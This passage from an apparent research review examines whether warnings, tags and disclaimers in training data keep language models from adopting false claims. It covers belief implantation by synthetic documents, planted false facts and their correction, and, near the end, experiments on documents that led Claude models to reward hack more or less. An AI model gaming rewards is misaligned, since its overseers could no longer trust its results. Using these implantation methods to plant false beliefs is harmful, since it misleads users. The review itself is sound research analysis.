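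The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of a document. It completely prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially lowered belief when models had to compare the true and false descriptions. On other tests, models still came to believe some of the more plausible claims.

| Label on the training text | Format | Belief in egregious claims | Belief in other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
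| Generic disclaimer | Documents | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Specific disclaimer | Documents | Reduced | Little or no change |
| "Makebelievistan" label | Documents | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Warning in the user's message | Conversations | Reduced | No change |
| Warning in the assistant's reply | Conversations | Reduced | No change |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | Prevented | Partly reduced |
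| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | Prevented | Prevented |

The instruction to pretend fully protected the model from learning the claims only when it appeared in a conversation. In documents, the instruction only partly worked. The conversation format was not enough by itself, since the model still learned plausible claims from conversations that carried a warning.

The belief carried over to test questions when training used ordinary disclaimers or put a tag in front of every standard document, even though the questions included neither. So even if the model tied the claim to the system prompt, the prompt's absence does not by itself explain why the belief disappeared in the pretending condition. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in that condition changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs, but they did not test this directly.

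This result is an important exception to the strong form of the hypothesis, because the qualifier prevented belief in every class of claim. However, an instruction to pretend differs from a statement that a claim is false, because it tells the model what to do with the claim and makes the assistant's replies the correct response to the prompt. A developer could add such an instruction to conversations written for training, but a web page that debunks a rumour or carries a correction notice doesn't normally contain one.

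The result also bears on the earlier doubt about whether a finetuned model is only playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that SDF does not remove this doubt. If finetuned models were only pretending, they should behave like a model told to pretend. Slocum and colleagues compared the two in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the false claim was subtle or concerned an event before the cutoff, the model told to pretend gave it up much more often than the finetuned one. This makes pretence a less likely explanation for those claims, although it can't rule out every kind of role-play.

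### Why the warnings may have had more effect than the scores show

A result of "little or no effect" is easy to overinterpret, partly because it may depend on the amount of training. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents without disclaimers. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, belief in the subtle claims and in those about events before the cutoff was already high on direct questions and multiple-choice tests, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising as the number of documents grew.

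Suppose a disclaimer removes three quarters of each document's effect. Then 40,000 documents with disclaimers would have the same effect as 10,000 without. For a plausible claim, the model would still end up near the top of the scale, and w, the share of the effect that survives the qualifier, would come out close to 1. For an egregious claim, the same disclaimer would produce a visible drop.

This is only a possibility, but it would produce the published pattern even if the model gave the warning equal weight for every claim. It would also fit the weak form of the hypothesis, since a careful reader would not have become any more inclined to believe the claim. It would fit the strong form less well, because the disclaimer would have removed most of each document's effect. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would help to decide between the two.

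Another possible explanation for the drop in belief in egregious claims is that almost anything weakens such beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues gave finetuned models a system prompt *supporting* the implanted claim, belief in the egregious claims fell significantly. When they trained on 2,000 different documents many times over instead of 40,000 once, belief in the "ignore below" claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent on direct questions, while belief in the more plausible claims fell little. So the disclaimer may have reduced belief in the egregious claims without the model taking its meaning into account.

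Scoring is also a problem, because the researchers discarded any answer to an open question that the judge found ambiguous. If 30 out of 100 answers agreed with the false claim, 10 agreed with the truth and 60 were too vague to classify, the reported belief rate would be 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. A model that took a warning partly into account might well give vaguer answers, and this method would hide the change. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by forcing a choice, but they give a model no way to express doubt.

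For claims about events after the cutoff, another problem is that the researchers picked surprising real events, so the original model often rated the false alternatives as more likely. This leaves little room for finetuning to raise belief further and makes w unreliable. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open questions in this class, and the finetuned models about 20 per cent. The scores exclude these refusals.

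The judge is a language model, and its instructions differed between tests. For downstream tasks, it had to label an answer ambiguous when in doubt. For causal implications, it generally had to count an answer that did not mention the false claim as agreeing with the truth. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Slocum and colleagues present the disclaimer results as bar charts without a table of values, so readers can only estimate w from the heights of the bars.

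### How far the result extends

The documents in the warning experiments differed from most false text in pretraining data. Tens of thousands of texts repeated one claim and its supporting details, each with the same kind of label at the top followed by several hundred words of plain assertion. A real hoax might appear in a few dozen places, some of which debunk it in every paragraph. Slocum and colleagues did not test qualifiers within the sentences that made the claim, such as "did not" or "allegedly". They also did not use the control described earlier for separating belief from association.

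Ordinary SDF, without warnings, works on many models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Belief in the claims was as strong or stronger in the larger models. It was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers could train only on conversations. Wang and colleagues got similar results with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and two other models. However, most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and SDF with warnings has been tested much less widely.

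Sutradhar and Roger (2026) partly replicated the basic method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. To compare it with ordinary SDF, they finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim, using the same four classes. These models maintained their claims better when challenged than the single model did. The replication did not include disclaimers, and it is not independent, since Roger is also an author of the earlier work by Wang and colleagues.

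Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF weakened models' ability to tell real people, places and things from fictional ones, even though the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They asked the models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real or fictional. Some of the fictional ones were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented. The score was the average probability a model gave to "real" for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model cannot tell them apart.

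The post *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track the effects of SDF in two small Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training changed the representations of unrelated control claims, which should have stayed the same. These representations were more stable in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the implanted claim did not always strongly affect related beliefs.

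A model trained on documents labelled false may therefore affirm their claim partly because it has become more likely to treat invented things in general as real. Researchers could check for this by also asking about false claims that appeared in none of the documents. The published disclaimer results don't separate this general effect from acceptance of the specific claim.

Independent tests of the disclaimers are hard to find, apart from the May 2026 paper excluded here. The strongest evidence in this group therefore comes from one team, which tested a small set of claims and tried most of the labels in only one form. Its experiments show that a clear warning does not reliably stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood that is repeated many times. Every document about the claim was false and carried the same label, so the model had no examples in which such warnings helped it predict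 which statements were true. The experiments did not test whether seeing such examples first would change the result.

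## Experiments in which models learn to heed a label

Slocum and colleagues' training data contained no examples in which a warning helped the model predict what was true. The tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues included such examples, and its results are the main evidence against a fixed bias.

### Two tags with no meaning of their own

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings that each stood for one person throughout the data. Some training examples were questions and answers that used only the alias. Others were "definitions", which linked an alias to a name and began with a tag of six random characters. A definition and a question never appeared in the same example, so the model had to connect them across examples.

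Suppose the tags are "qwerty" and "mzkpdo". In the first stage of finetuning, every definition tagged "qwerty" agrees with the answers in the training data, and every definition tagged "mzkpdo" conflicts with them. For example, the model reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, elsewhere, that xyz was a queen. Cleopatra was a queen, so the definition helps the model predict the answer. The model also reads "mzkpdo abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are false of Socrates. They might place abc in the UK.

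In the second stage, the researchers finetune the same model on definitions alone. The people and aliases are new, and no questions about them appear in training.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | mzkpdo abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | mzkpdo qwe Curie |
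| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model absorbed the definition | Scientist | Scientist |

The test counts "Scientist" as correct in both columns, so the two new definitions differ only in their tag. Pretraining can't have taught the model anything about random strings, and nothing in the second stage rewards it for treating them differently. It also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. If it gives more correct answers about bgn than about qwe, the first stage must have changed how it learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary finetuning produces it without a procedure designed for it.

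The experiment used a version of Pythia, an open model, with 2.8 billion weights. It ran 20 times, each time with a new random seed, new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups.

### What the tags changed

After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was larger when the researchers asked for the name directly, as in "What is the name of bgn?", although the model answered fewer of these questions correctly overall.

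The difference grew as the tags became more reliable. In a variant of the first stage, some definitions with the good tag conflicted with the answers, and an equal share of those with the bad tag agreed with them. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed definitions according to whether the answers supported them. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, they outweighed the questions and answers in the training data. The model then absorbed *wrong* definitions with the good tag more than *right* definitions with the bad one.

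The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion weights and grew with size, perhaps partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the answers about abc conflict with the definition. The effect also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and with a second dataset, about films, books and other creative works. In T5-3B, a model with a different design, it appeared with the questions about people but not with those about creative works.

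The effect does not require pretraining or text. A small language model trained from scratch on definitions such as "xyz 42", and on questions about whether xyz's number appeared in a list, showed a weak but statistically significant effect. So did an image-recognition network that received the tag as a pattern of squares along the top of a picture. The effect therefore does not depend on knowledge of how labels work on the web.

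Word order mattered a great deal. The standard order was tag, alias, name. When the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model did poorly at identifying people from their aliases whichever tag the definition carried, since a tag can hardly affect the use of information that the model cannot retrieve. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same one-way learning with their invented celebrities.

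Moving the tag to the end, after the name, removed the effect on direct questions about names and weakened it on the standard questions. This may be because the tag is then no longer part of the context from which the model predicts the name. If the same holds for ordinary prose, a correction at the foot of an article would have less effect than a warning at the top. Slocum and colleagues mostly used the top of the document, which would be the more favourable position.

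### What the model absorbed anyway

The unreliable definitions still had some influence on the model's answers. In the first stage, the model trained on five answers about each person, and the researchers tested it on the sixth. It did slightly worse on people with a misleading definition than on people with no definition. Definitions such as "mzkpdo abc Socrates" had this effect even though treating abc as Socrates would have made the five training answers about abc harder to predict.

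In another version of the experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the good tag and ignore those with the bad tag, even for people and aliases it had never seen. So the same kind of label could make a model ignore a statement in its prompt, but only reduced how much the model absorbed from a statement in separate training examples. This is a milder form of the gap between reading and training that the hypothesis describes.

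In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included a third tag that the model had not seen before. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions carrying this new tag than with those carrying the *reliable* one, a result they say they are unsure how to explain. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected.

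The comparison between the unreliable tag and the new one is more relevant to the hypothesis, since it resembles the comparison between documents with a warning and documents without. As expected, the model absorbed less with the unreliable tag than with the new one. The results for the new tag do cast doubt on whether a model absorbs *more* from a source with a good reputation than from an unknown one.

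The researchers also skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", so the model could rely only on its pretraining for their meaning. It absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when asked directly about names, but not when asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. This is one of the few finetuning results on negation next to the claim itself, and the attribute result is what the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers mention the experiment only in a footnote, without figures. The lack of a difference on attributes could mean that the model used the negated definitions as readily as the asserted ones, or that it barely used either.

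In these experiments, a tag is "reliable" if the definitions it marks agree with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could therefore make a bad source look reliable. They also stress that they used toy datasets and that the effect has yet to be reproduced with the data real models train on. They suggest mechanisms for the effect, including one based on how training updates from different examples align, but consider none conclusive.

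### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar test with labels that look more like those on real text. They invented 60 chatbots and wrote two conflicting descriptions of what each one did, attributing one to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it gives the opposite of an adjective.

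For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained a description with no source, which matched one of the two conflicting reports. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its report. After finetuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the researchers asked it what the other 20 chatbots did. The training data contained only the two conflicting reports about each of these.

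| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model sided with TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five finetuning runs. At 75 per cent reliability, a model that copied the proportions in its training data would have sided with TechNews in 75 per cent of cases. The finetuned model did so in 92 per cent. This is closer to what a sensible reader would do when asked for a single best guess, because the more reliable source is more likely to be right about every chatbot.

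TechNews was the more reliable source in every unequal condition, and its name may make it sound better informed about chatbots. But in the last row, where the sources were equally reliable, the model favoured TechNews only slightly, so the name alone can't account for the scores above 90.

These scores suggest a much stronger effect than the "small but significant" one that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe, but the task was easier. The model had to choose between two descriptions of the same chatbot, so even a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. When a model is trained on a false document with a warning, it has no competing claim to choose instead. GPT-3 was also more than 60 times as large as the Pythia model.

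Perhaps most importantly, the test asked the model only to recall a description. In other experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that models could recall a description much more easily than they could act on it, for instance by replying in German. When they tested whether a model would behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive. By the standard used in the SDF experiments, the source test therefore measures a shallow kind of belief.

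*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers one interpretation of both sets of experiments: the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the other statements it has seen. If so, a label that explains none of those statements, such as the warning on Slocum and colleagues' documents, would give the model no grounds for an inference.

### Source names in pretraining data

Pretraining text could carry informative labels of this kind, because every web page has an address. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a simplified version by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. One eighth of the text came from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times in training. The other seven eighths came from "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The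 researchers then measured how many bits of knowledge about the useful people the model stored per weight.

Adding junk to the training data made the model store up to 20 times less useful knowledge, even though the useful facts appeared just as often. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the model trained with the token stored as much as one trained on 100 exposures without junk. The training included no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia, and suggest that models can learn without instruction which domains are worth learning from.

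This result supports the idea that a label can steer what a model stores, and the effect is large. But the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones and differed in how often their facts recurred. The model also learned almost nothing from the junk, whether or not the useful text carried a token. The token helped the model learn the useful text, but this doesn't show that a token can prevent a model from learning junk.

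False documents in SDF differ from this junk because they repeat one claim thousands of times. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced their junk with highly repetitive text about only 1,000 people, it no longer interfered with the useful facts, so there was no loss for a token to repair. They also found that marking the junk with its own token worked as well as marking the useful text. They considered this impractical because low-quality text comes from many websites, but a developer who has already identified a set of false documents wouldn't have that problem.

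Later researchers tried labels on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining and omits the addresses at the end, so that the finished model also works without them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33 per cent. Putting a suitable address in the prompt further improved the finished model's performance and reduced harmful output, so the model had evidently learned to associate addresses with kinds of content.

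Not every label helps in this way. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores do speed up training but coarse ones don't. It also found that even coarse labels made a document's topic easier to read from the model's activations, so a model can take in a label without learning any faster from the text that follows.

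A warning that a document is false is about as coarse as a label can be, which is a reason for caution about applying these results to disclaimers. It is only a limited reason, because the experiments measured the speed of learning and general performance. They did not test whether a model believed the same false statements less when they came from a disreputable address than from a reputable one.

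Ordinary pretraining data usually lacks even these labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy sources, notes that models train on undifferentiated documents without metadata. To the extent that models learn to tell sources apart, they must rely mainly on superficial features of style. This may help explain why Slocum and colleagues' models believed documents that cited no real institution as readily as those that did. Their earlier training had not linked a source's name to the truth of its statements as closely as the tags do in these experiments.

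### A tag that makes a model accept its contents

The work described so far concerns labels that accompany a claim during training. Sutradhar and Roger instead taught a model to accept any claim placed in a tag in its prompt. They took about ten thousand false claims from 31 subject areas and generated documents about them, as in ordinary SDF. Each training example had a claim in a tag named "facts", followed by a document about it. In one example, the claim was that a spacecraft had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026, and the document was a wistful farewell to the storm. They trained the model to predict only the document, not the tag.

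The researchers then put claims that had never appeared in training into the tag and asked about them. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the claim without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. An answer that began "the provided facts say" failed, even if it followed the claim.

The original model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.09 on simple questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.65 after training on 100 claims, with 100 documents per claim, and 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims. Each tenfold increase in the number of claims added about 0.1. The variety of claims mattered more than the number of documents. In a separate test with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32.

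Some of this improvement came from a change in how the model talked about the claims. In that separate test, the original model went along with the claim in the tag 30 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt only 8 per cent of the time. The gap was wider for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it followed the tag about 90 per cent of the time but did so without citing it at most 20 per cent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief is tag-following.

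Other tests suggest that the smaller model did more than go along with the prompt. It used the claims in programming tasks and when reasoning about their consequences, often inventing supporting details. It maintained a false claim through two rounds of objections in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Its activations showed little sign that it treated the claims as false.

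The learned tendency to accept claims carried over less well to claims from other sources. One generator produced all the training claims and most of the test claims. On false claims from two public datasets, such as the claim that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable, the score was only about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and about 0.6 after training on 4,000. The model may have partly learned to recognise a particular style of claim.

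The most useful finding for the hypothesis is that the model had to see how to respond without the tag before it learned to accept the false claims only with the tag. When trained on tagged documents alone, it affirmed false claims at a rate of 0.56 or more even with no tag in the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated tag, each with the answer the original model would have given. With these examples and a low learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level. Slocum and colleagues' training data contained web pages without a warning, but no true documents about the same subject to contrast with the false ones.

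The tag governs acceptance in that the model can answer the same question differently depending on whether a claim is inside the tag, even for claims it never trained on. The model could not do this if it believed or rejected claims by their content alone.

But the experiment doesn't show that a model would heed the label "false". The tag presents its contents as facts, and the documents that follow support them. If training does push models towards accepting what they read, Sutradhar and Roger's training reinforced that tendency. They mixed in true claims to keep the model from learning that the tag marks falsehoods, so that lesson seemed possible to them, but they did not test it. The claim is also in the prompt when the model answers, whereas the hypothesis concerns claims that stay in the weights after the text and its label are gone.

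A closer test would finetune a model on many claims marked "false", along with text showing that the marking is correct. It would then finetune the model on new claims with the same marking but no supporting text, and ask the model about the new claims. The unreliable tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work comes closest, but it is a random string rather than a readable warning, and it is attached to one-line definitions rather than full documents.

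*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a partly similar training method. Developers would make explicitly labelled falsehoods 5 to 10 per cent of the finetuning data and pair each with a correction, so that the model learns to reject such claims. The model could then learn to use the label to predict the correction. But it might reject the falsehoods only because the corrections taught it the true version of each claim. To find out whether the label contributes anything, researchers would have to give the same model new labelled falsehoods without corrections.

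## What models take from fiction, corrected errors and retracted papers

Pretraining data contains many novels, which describe invented events as plainly as newspapers describe real ones. Even so, models usually treat Sherlock Holmes and Hogwarts as fictional. This would be hard to explain if training made a model store every claim in the training data as true.

### Why novels rarely fool models

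The most likely explanation is the amount of text *about* famous novels. Encyclopedias, reviews and school essays describe Hogwarts as a fictional school. In such a sentence, "fictional" is part of the claim, so a model could learn it even if it ignored every label on the novels themselves. SDF included no such text about its false documents.

Other differences may contribute. Magic conflicts with much of what a model learns elsewhere, and in SDF, the implanted claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were the least robust. Novels tell much of their story through scenes and dialogue, whereas synthetic documents worked better when they stated the claim directly. A model may also learn that text written like a novel does little to help predict the rest of its training data, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to absorb less from definitions when a tag indicated they were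 unreliable.

A commenter on the forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that other text probably reinforces popular science fiction novels more than it reinforces synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues found that reinforcement makes a claim easier to implant, so popularity alone should make a famous novel more convincing than an obscure one. So it matters whether the surrounding text repeats the story as fact or discusses it as a story.

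These explanations are conjectures, but they predict different mistakes. If models learn that characters are invented from text about the novels, they should be less sure of this for characters in forgotten novels. If models instead notice conflicts with their other knowledge, they should reject the dragons but accept a plausible detail, such as the opening date of an invented railway. Researchers could write new novels, including one in which the Tarvel Bridge collapses. They could then finetune one copy of a model on the novels alone and another on the novels and their reviews.

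### Invented events in realistic documents

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA* from documents that lack most of the clues that show a novel is fiction. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events that might have happened on Earth, such as the launch of ice cream carts run by AI. The instructions ruled out time travel, space travel and the word "fictional". GPT-4o expanded each event into a sheet of names, places, dates and reasons, then wrote 15 documents from the sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

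GPT-4o also wrote five questions for each of the 1,500 documents. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036 of the 7,500. They made these into multiple-choice questions with four options. Then they trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of texts, about 5% from the invented documents and the rest from the web.

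In one experiment, they trained on two thirds of the events and held out the others. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on those it had. Training on web text alone brought no such gain, so the invented documents must have caused it, but mostly without teaching the model the facts being tested. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that their models seem to learn mainly from general patterns in the documents. The small extra gain on the trained events might come from individual facts, they add, but their experiments don't prove it.

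Some of the gain came from a flaw in the test. The wrong options were answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including ones that asked for a person's name. The untrained model often preferred it. Of the answers that became correct after training, 26 per cent of those on trained events and about 30 per cent of those on held-out events replaced "Western and Eastern". The researchers looked for shared names and words that might explain the rest of the gain, but found nothing conclusive.

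Models gained more when the training documents covered every event, so they probably learned some of the facts. They gained least from the fact sheets, which list the invented facts most directly, even though they had memorised most of the sheets used in training. There were only 100 sheets in total, so the models saw the same ones repeatedly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of repetition.

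Without the held-out events, a researcher would have attributed 13 points to facts the model had learned. The disclaimer experiments lack this control. The questions also don't test whether the model believes the claims, since a model that names the invented discoverer of the "Waterfall Whisper" may have stored him as a fictional character.

### Planted capitals

False claims about capital cities are easier to test because the correct answers are rarely disputed. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on short false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They used 1,000 such statements per country, none with a qualifier. They trained a matched copy of each model in the same way on the true capitals.

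The researchers first compared the probabilities that each model gave to the planted and the true capital as the ending of a sentence. The models trained on false sentences gave the planted capital the higher probability in 95.8 to 100 per cent of these comparisons.

They then used the models' knowledge in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. The model isn't shown the board or told about the game. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among a particular four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers. The questions are arranged so that one wrong answer can't change the result. Blind guessing would find the true capital 12.5 per cent of the time.

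| Model | Preferred the planted capital when asked directly | Planted capital picked in the game, after true → false training | True capital picked in the game, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
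| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Training on false claims raised the share of planted choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points across all eight models. Most of the models still picked the true capital on a large majority of boards. By the standard used in the SDF experiments, the models had learned a false sentence but hardly treated it as true.

The training data may explain why. It repeated a few sentence patterns many times, and Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on paraphrases of a claim did poorly when they had to use it in other reasoning. At least for the two smallest Qwen models, the data also kept 465 true statements about each capital alongside the 1,000 false ones. The game hides part of the effect, since the rule picks the planted city only if several answers favour it. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the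 smallest model favoured the planted city on 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after truthful training.

A model can also pass the direct test and still have absorbed some of the falsehood. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in the smaller model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only three boards on average. The model's preference for the true capital in these cases had fallen from overwhelming to almost nothing. A measure of belief that records only which answer the model prefers would miss this change, so a model may have absorbed part of a claim even when a disclaimer experiment reports no belief in it.

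### Correcting a planted fact

A model may keep repeating false statements after its developer stops training it on them. Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of their Qwen models on text that left out the affected countries. The models then gave the planted city in response to 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the truth did restore the direct answers. In a version of the experiment where false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights received 2,048 further updates on the true statements. It then preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons, but picked it only 10.8 per cent of the time in the game, slightly worse than chance. A copy originally trained on true statements scored 88.4 per cent in the game after the same correction.

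The researchers describe this as a correction that restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. That is accurate, but the corrected model was not simply acting on the false belief, since it picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Before the correction, the model had scored between 81 and 94 per cent in the game, so its decisions broke down during the correction. Afterwards it answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, and it did badly even on questions where both capitals were on the same side, so that believing in either one should have led to the same answer. The model seems to have lost the ability to use its knowledge in this kind of question. It is unclear why this happened only to the model with a history of false training.

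The damage was much smaller when the false statements were added to the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent, and the model did not consistently do worse than a truthfully trained copy. Real training data is closer to this case, since false claims about well-known facts usually appear alongside true ones.

The dramatic result also comes from one small model and three training runs. The researchers had planned nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six of them the model did not play the game well enough to pass a preliminary test. In separate experiments with Llama and Gemma, correction harmed even the truthfully trained models, so the loss there is not evidence about the effect of false training.

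### Wording that survives training

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment involves a local qualifier, which is rare in finetuning studies. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, mostly for lesser matters, and had charged 24 over *allegedly* deliberate fires.

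The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so the models sometimes repeated the accusation without the figure from the posts.

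In a controlled version, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

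The cautious wording evidently affected what the models learned. In at least half of their answers, the models trained on it described people as charged over alleged deliberate fires. This is some evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis for local qualifiers, because a model that stored only the accusation would not be expected to include the word "alleged".

The evidence is limited because each row comes from 12 answers by one small model. The two wordings also differ in more than the qualifier. A model that dropped "alleged" would say that police charged people over deliberate fires, which the scoring would not count as an arrest for arson. The models may also have learned to repeat the cautious phrase without taking it to mean that the charges were unproven. A cleaner test would keep "arrested for arson" in every passage and add only "allegedly" or "did not".

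The bushfire models did respond to better information in the prompt. When the question included an explanation of the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts contained arson claims, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Documents about a model's own behaviour

Developers have a practical reason to care about denials that describe the model itself. Under a crude version of the hypothesis, a page explaining that an AI system never cheats might teach the model to cheat, because the page mentions cheating.

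In preliminary work from 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They produced one set of documents about a fictional Claude that never reward hacks and another about a fictional Claude that often does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Both used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in their effects to word frequency.

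After training on the documents, the models worked on invented office tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a flawed phone. These are the results for the largest model in the main series and for a version of Haiku, a smaller Claude model:

| Measure | Model | Before | After "Claude never does this" | After "Claude often does this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Largest model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
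| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward | Largest model | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The denials reduced reward hacking in every model except the smallest, which had trouble staying on task at all. A model that had learned only the association between "Claude" and "reward hacking" would have reward hacked more. The drop was small, but the starting rates were under 5 per cent, which left little room for a larger one. The denials also made Haiku less likely to give users the answers their politics suggested they wanted.

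The lower half of the table looks more like support for the hypothesis, because the denials slightly *increased* the models' reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Some of the documents denied the behaviour but endorsed the motive behind it, arguing that following the user's intention is the best way to get a high reward, so a model that believed them might well think more about reward.

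These documents described an honest Claude at length, which gave the model a positive picture to learn. Unlike a false report with a warning at the top, they didn't assert that Claude cheats and then withdraw the claim. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model a negative fact, as Kassner and Schütze's artificial sentences did on a much smaller scale. It doesn't show that a short denial can cancel a long assertion.

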